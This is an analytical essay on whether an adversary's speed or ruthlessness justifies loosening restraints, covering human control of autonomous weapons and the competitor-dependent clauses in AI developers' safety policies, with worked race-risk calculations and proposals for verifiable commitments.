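Kendall worries that an enemy might have two advantages, speed and indifference to civilians. Speed gives the defender the better reason to loosen its restraints. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Suppose 20 attack drones will reach a warship in 20 seconds. An operator who spent five seconds on each could approve shots at only four. A gun that fires automatically might stop them all, and on the open sea it would endanger few bystanders. ARI would exempt time-critical defence from its rule, and the Pentagon's directive already makes a similar allowance.

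This is a good reason to let the gun fire by itself, but it depends on the power of the enemy's weapons rather than his ruthlessness. A scrupulous enemy's drones would arrive just as quickly.

Ruthlessness can matter when both sides are attacking. Suppose two armed robots meet in a city street. The enemy's robot shoots at once at anything that looks like a weapon, while the defender's waits five seconds for a person's approval. The defender will lose many of these encounters because the enemy's lack of scruple makes him faster, as Kendall feared. But the defender loses machines rather than soldiers, so it can often respond by sending more robots or armouring them better.

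The defender could also let its robots return fire automatically, as Kendall's Israeli tank would without the soldier. Civilians would keep some protection, because the enemy reveals his position by shooting. The danger to them is much greater if he shoots from an apartment block, because returning fire in a fraction of a second leaves no time to find out who else is inside. Commanders could forbid automatic fire in such places in advance. Perkins suggested a similar approach in 2016, in which people study where civilians are likely to be and write the rules of engagement before sending the machine.

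### When the enemy does not care whom he kills

An enemy's indifference to civilians is a much weaker reason to match it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as an Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that autonomous weapons may work in the upper air or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a machine can tell fighters from civilians 99 per cent of the time and scans 1,000 people in a town, five of whom are fighters. It will identify about five fighters correctly and mistake about ten civilians for fighters. If a person needs a minute to check each of the 15, the checks take 15 minutes. An enemy who doesn't care about the ten civilians can save that time by skipping the checks.

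A defender who also skipped the checks would save the same 15 minutes, and sometimes that might matter. But the defender would save that time even against an enemy who checked every target, so this enemy's indifference is no additional reason to skip them. The ten civilians would be just as innocent, and killing them would not stop any of the enemy's drones.

Careful identification also protects the defender's own troops. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all led Ramos to believe that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The episode is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to people, because the mistaken judgment was his own. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped.

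Work made a related point in 2019, when he attacked campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* reports his argument that a broadly worded ban would also prohibit AI that helps people aim more precisely and so kill fewer civilians. If he is right about such systems, an army can adopt them without caring any less about civilians, and should do so whatever the enemy does.

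The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a ban, worries more about cheap swarms of small drones that would let terrorists and ruthless regimes kill huge numbers of people. Better air defences might protect people from such a swarm, but building another swarm to use against a regime's subjects would not.

### What the enemy would have to do

A government might promise to keep people in control of its weapons until an enemy stops doing the same, but it would have trouble knowing when that had happened. A drone leaves the same crater whether a pilot or its software chose the target. If the drone still hits after the defender jams its radio link, nobody was steering it at the end, but someone may have picked the target before the link failed. Engineers who examine the wreckage might find software that can select targets but still not know whether the crew had turned it on.

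Even specialists who have studied the war in Ukraine closely struggle to describe how autonomous its weapons are. In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning drones that can plan and carry out a whole attack themselves. They think Russia has come closest, and later write that it is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements may be true if they use "autonomous" in different senses, but a government could not safely base a promise on a word this ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that countries have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the competing terms.

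If neither side can check whether people still make the other's decisions to fire, each may assume they don't and remove people from its own. A defender would do better to rely on something it can measure, such as how many weapons are coming and how fast. If an attack is too fast for people to answer, the defender can let machines shoot down the incoming weapons and keep its other restraints. The enemy's killing of civilians is no reason to give other civilians less protection, even though counting those deaths would be easier than inspecting the enemy's software.

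Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomous weapons now, on its own training grounds, so that it can keep pace without giving up its principles. Doing so would help it prepare for a faster enemy without putting foreign civilians at risk. The harder problem is keeping the option of human control once the weapons are in service. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people. An army that comes to rely on one operator for every hundred drones cannot restore human approval for each strike without grounding most of its drones.

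## Safety commitments that depend on what rival AI developers do

Unlike its limits on military use, some of Anthropic's promises about when to stop building dangerous AI now depend on its competitors.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger that AI models might reach and safeguards for each level. The company committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. The safeguards had to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

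Anthropic's promise had an exception, much like Walzer's supreme emergency. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. It would consult governments first. In October 2024 Anthropic set a lower threshold in a footnote, which said it might weaken its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate AI.

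### The end of the unilateral promise

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise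 to pause dangerous AI development*.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an Anthropic insider, defends the change. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 support this. But the post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Anyone who relied on that impression, including a rival deciding how careful to be, was counting on a firmer promise than Anthropic had made.

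GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives the change qualified support in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It also fears that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. A modest promise that a company will keep is more useful to its rivals than an ambitious one they expect it to abandon, but the public still needs some protection in the cases the modest promise doesn't cover.

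### The three competitor clauses

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains three clauses.

- Anthropic in the lead. Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then promises to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
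- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as long as that takes.
- General upleveling. A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily any delay.

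A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could reach that threshold with models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. It could also reach it through a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, to twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Automation would have to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend would have to seem likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, the effective computing power behind AI grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

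These clauses leave a large gap. Suppose five developers are close to the threshold. Four can show that their safeguards are strong, and the fifth is careless or refuses inspection. If Anthropic is one of the four, neither of the clauses that require delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. Yet people who say that a ruthless rival makes restraint too risky usually have this case in mind.

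The gap also weakens the incentive for other companies to be careful. A rival might try to get Anthropic to slow down by proving its own models safe, but this will not work if even one other competitor does not do the same. If five rivals each had an independent 90 per cent chance of providing strong evidence of safety, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five did so.

Anthropic may still pause in cases the clauses don't cover, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It stated this freedom more clearly in April 2026, after readers asked about the wording. But every company is free to pause, so rivals can infer little from this freedom about what Anthropic will do.

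### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Anthropic judges whether each condition holds, and expects often to lack the information to be sure. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that competitors create anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This is a real check, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

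If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a risk report on a highly capable model, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. A critical opinion can embarrass Anthropic, but the reviewer has no power to stop the company from proceeding.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But the competitor clauses refer to highly capable models, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the 10 November decision brings any of those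 clauses closer to applying.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the evidence up to July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe at that time, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold. Competitors are unlikely to be able to tell whether a condition holds when people with this much access can't agree on it.

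### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main American competitors have also made their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

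The last of these conditions sets a minimum level for OpenAI's safeguards, but that level depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The only obstacle would be OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk.

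The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It did not specify what event would release the company from these safeguards or what steps the company would take first.

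OpenAI's version was the clearest about what the company would do before loosening its commitments. Anthropic's clauses instead describe when the company must be more careful and leave other cases to its discretion. Under all three companies' policies, each company decides for itself whether its rivals have failed.

### A race in numbers

The argument against one developer pausing alone assumes that the world is safer if a careful developer stays ahead, even if it has to hurry. Whether that is true depends on how much safety the careful developer gives up, how dangerous its rival is, and what the rival does next.

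Suppose a careful developer and a reckless rival are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if the careful developer wins without hurrying, 25 per cent if it wins by hurrying, and 50 per cent if the rival wins. If the careful developer doesn't hurry, it wins 40 per cent of the time, so the total risk is 40 per cent of 5 plus 60 per cent of 50, or 32 per cent. If it hurries and the rival doesn't change its behaviour, it wins 80 per cent of the time, and the total risk falls to 30 per cent.

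The rival may hurry too. If each then wins half the time, and the rival's extra corner-cutting raises its own risk to 60 per cent, the total risk becomes 42.5 per cent. Against a fairly careful rival, whose victory would carry a risk of 20 per cent, hurrying raises the total risk even if the rival never responds.

| Rival | Total risk if the careful developer keeps its pace | Total risk if it hurries |
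|---|---|---|
| Reckless, does not respond | 32% | 30% |
| Reckless, hurries in response | 32% | 42.5% |
| Fairly careful, does not respond | 14% | 24% |

By rushing, the careful developer wins an extra 40 per cent of the races, all of which the reckless rival would otherwise have won. In those races the risk falls from 50 to 25 per cent, which lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points. But the careful developer would have won another 40 per cent of the races without rushing, and in those haste raises the risk from 5 to 25 per cent, which adds 8 points. The net reduction is only 2 points. As in the earlier test for harsh means, the added chance of success has to justify the harm done to get it.

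On these figures, haste helps only if the rival's victory would carry a risk above 45 per cent. A developer that can't tell whether its rival is reckless (50 per cent) or fairly careful (20 per cent) would have to be at least 83 per cent sure the rival is reckless for haste to help. Even against a rival known to be reckless, haste helps only if the chance of a response is below 16 per cent. AI companies watch one another closely, so the chance is probably higher than that.

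Each company is also likely to think that it is the careful one. Suppose two careful developers wrongly believe each other to be reckless, and both hurry because they fear the other winning. The risk is then 25 per cent, when it would have been 5 per cent whoever won if both had kept their pace.

### When the rival is ruthless

These figures count only unintended disasters, so they reflect the rival's recklessness, not its ruthlessness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Such a state might develop AI carefully and then use it to dominate other countries.

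Suppose the fairly careful rival would dominate the others if it won without an accident. If domination were a quarter as bad as disaster, the rival's victory would be as bad as a 40 per cent risk of disaster (the 20 per cent risk of an accident plus a quarter of the other 80 per cent). Keeping pace would still be better than haste, with a total equivalent risk of 26 per cent against 28. If domination were half as bad as disaster, the rival's victory would be as bad as a 60 per cent risk, and haste would be better, at 32 per cent against 38 for keeping pace.

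So a rival's ruthlessness can give a careful developer a reason to hurry, because losing would be worse. But it doesn't make the rival less likely to respond by hurrying too. If the rival did, so that each side won half the time and the rival's accident risk rose to 30 per cent, the careful developer's haste would bring the total risk to 45 per cent.

### What published models add

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that predates the companies' policies. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where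 *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can just overtake it by cutting its own safety to slightly below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower overtakes if

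*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of *Δ*/*e* and no more, unless its lead is so large that it can be perfectly safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, for a 20 per cent risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 the risk rises to 60 per cent, and with an enmity of 1 it rises to 80 per cent.

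Armstrong and his colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this calculation. The leader has to skimp on safety because the follower dreads losing. The leader could therefore be safer if it made its own victory less frightening, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits. Companies make their own victory more frightening when they describe their rivals as enemies they must beat by any means.

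In the model, the race can also become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a trailing team that knows the gap is small also knows how little safety it must give up to win. Information about safeguards may have the opposite effect, since it can reassure a trailing team that no one is neglecting safety.

Recent work pays more attention to how states would respond. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is also a reason not to race. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, other states have grounds to attack before it wins. Haste also makes it more likely that everyone loses control of the technology. The United States and China might then both prefer mutual restraint, if each could trust the other to keep to it.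 In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. If so, a rival that cannot match a developer's speed may still respond with sabotage.

Neither these works nor the race example above estimates the real probabilities, but they show why a claim that rivals are dangerous is not enough to justify haste. Anyone who argues for haste on those grounds also has to say how the rivals will react.

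### What a lead can buy

Amodei wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them. He denies that his strategy is to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, although he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

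In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence gets others to race too. Since Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place, Mowshowitz thinks being in the lead is a poor reason to race. He also considers the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

The race example gives Mowshowitz some support. Influence over a rival's safety matters only if the rival wins, which happens more often when the careful developer doesn't hurry. If the careful developer can reduce the reckless rival's risk by 10 percentage points from second place, keeping its pace gives a total risk of 26 per cent. To do as well by hurrying, it would have to reduce the rival's risk by 20 points from the lead, about twice as much, even if the rival did not respond.

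The case for staying in front is stronger if the leader uses its advantage to make its own system safer. If safety research cut the risk of a hurried victory from 25 to 15 per cent, the total risk would fall from 30 to 22 per cent, provided the rival did not respond. If the rival responded as before, the total would be 37.5 per cent, still worse than keeping pace. To match keeping pace, the research would have to cut the risk of a hurried victory to 4 per cent, which is lower than the risk of an unhurried one.

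Rivals may also be slow because they lack the means to go faster rather than because they have scruples. A developer short of advanced chips might already be working as fast as it can. It then cannot speed up if the careful developer hurries, which removes the main objection to hurrying. But it is also less of a threat. If the careful developer would beat it 70 per cent of the time without hurrying and 90 per cent of the time by hurrying, the total risk is 18.5 per cent without hurrying and 27.5 per cent with it.

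Keeping chips from a reckless rival may therefore do more good than hurrying. Suppose export controls slow the rival just enough for the careful developer to win half the time at its normal pace. The total risk falls from 32 to 27.5 per cent, lower than hurrying achieves, and the careful developer gives up no safety. But if the controls make the rival more desperate and its risk rises to 60 per cent, the total is 32.5 per cent and the benefit disappears. Amodei supports both export controls on China and talks about safety, which seems sensible, since the talks may make a desperate response less likely.

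### Six weeks' delay

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in late November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which its competitor clauses did not require. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). No security incident had prompted the delay. When a model advances the field, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors.

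Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that it is willing to slow down a little on its own, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that it would not. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition concerns Anthropic's own safeguards, so a rival's recklessness alone would not release the company from it, although Anthropic could still change its mind.

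The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always force companies to race.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The two claims can both be true, because Anthropic may give up several weeks in the race to release its next model while its researchers, who have not stopped work, lose very little time.

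Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a rule about using new models causes more delay than a single postponement, because it applies to every model.

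Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. His plan also depends on what the rival does, but it starts with restraint and uses negotiation to establish whether the rival is reckless. Anthropic's clauses have the opposite default, requiring a delay only when the company has strong evidence that its rivals are either behind or safe.

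Under Lifland's plan, a government that wanted to catch up could prolong talks to keep the other side paused, and somebody would have to decide when talks had failed. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a lone pause could not last long enough. If he is right, the best reason to pause alone is that it may persuade others to join.

### Commitments that rivals can use

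A conditional commitment can influence a rival only if the rival can tell what it must do to keep the restraint in place. Anthropic's policy makes this difficult. A competitor cannot see whether Anthropic has a highly capable model. Anthropic has revised its definition of such a model twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even a competitor that knew whether Anthropic had one would have to guess what Anthropic regards as strong evidence of safety.

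A better trigger would be something outsiders can observe. For example, a developer could make its restraint depend on whether a named competitor gives independent evaluators access, publishes its risk assessments, or waits a set number of days before using a new model for research. These steps are imperfect signs of safety, but the competitor can choose to take them, and nobody has to estimate how fast AI is improving.

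Someone other than the company that would benefit from loosening should judge whether it is justified. Evaluators with employee-level access have begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei wants the law to require them at all leading developers, but access alone isn't enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason has some weight, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting whether a company had kept its commitment without revealing how capable its models were.

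When a company weakens a safeguard because of a rival, it should also announce what the rival would have to do for the safeguard to return. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, they are hard to take back, so a company has more reason to keep its protections against theft whatever its rivals do.

Suppose four developers each promise to wait 60 days before using a new model in AI research, as long as the others do too. Evaluators inside each company report only whether the company waited. If they confirm a violation, the other three may cut their waiting period to 30 days until the violator completes a full wait, when they return to 60. If a report is late or unclear, the waiting period stays at 60 days. Requiring confirmation guards against the cycles of retaliation that mistakes can start under tit-for-tat, and the companies keep the remaining 30 days in reserve.

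A fifth developer, perhaps in another country, might refuse to admit evaluators. Under Anthropic's present clauses, that refusal could release everyone from their commitments. The four could instead leave the fifth out of the agreement and decide in advance how close behind them it would have to be before they shortened their own waits. While it remained further behind, its lack of scruples would not change their obligations to each other or the public.
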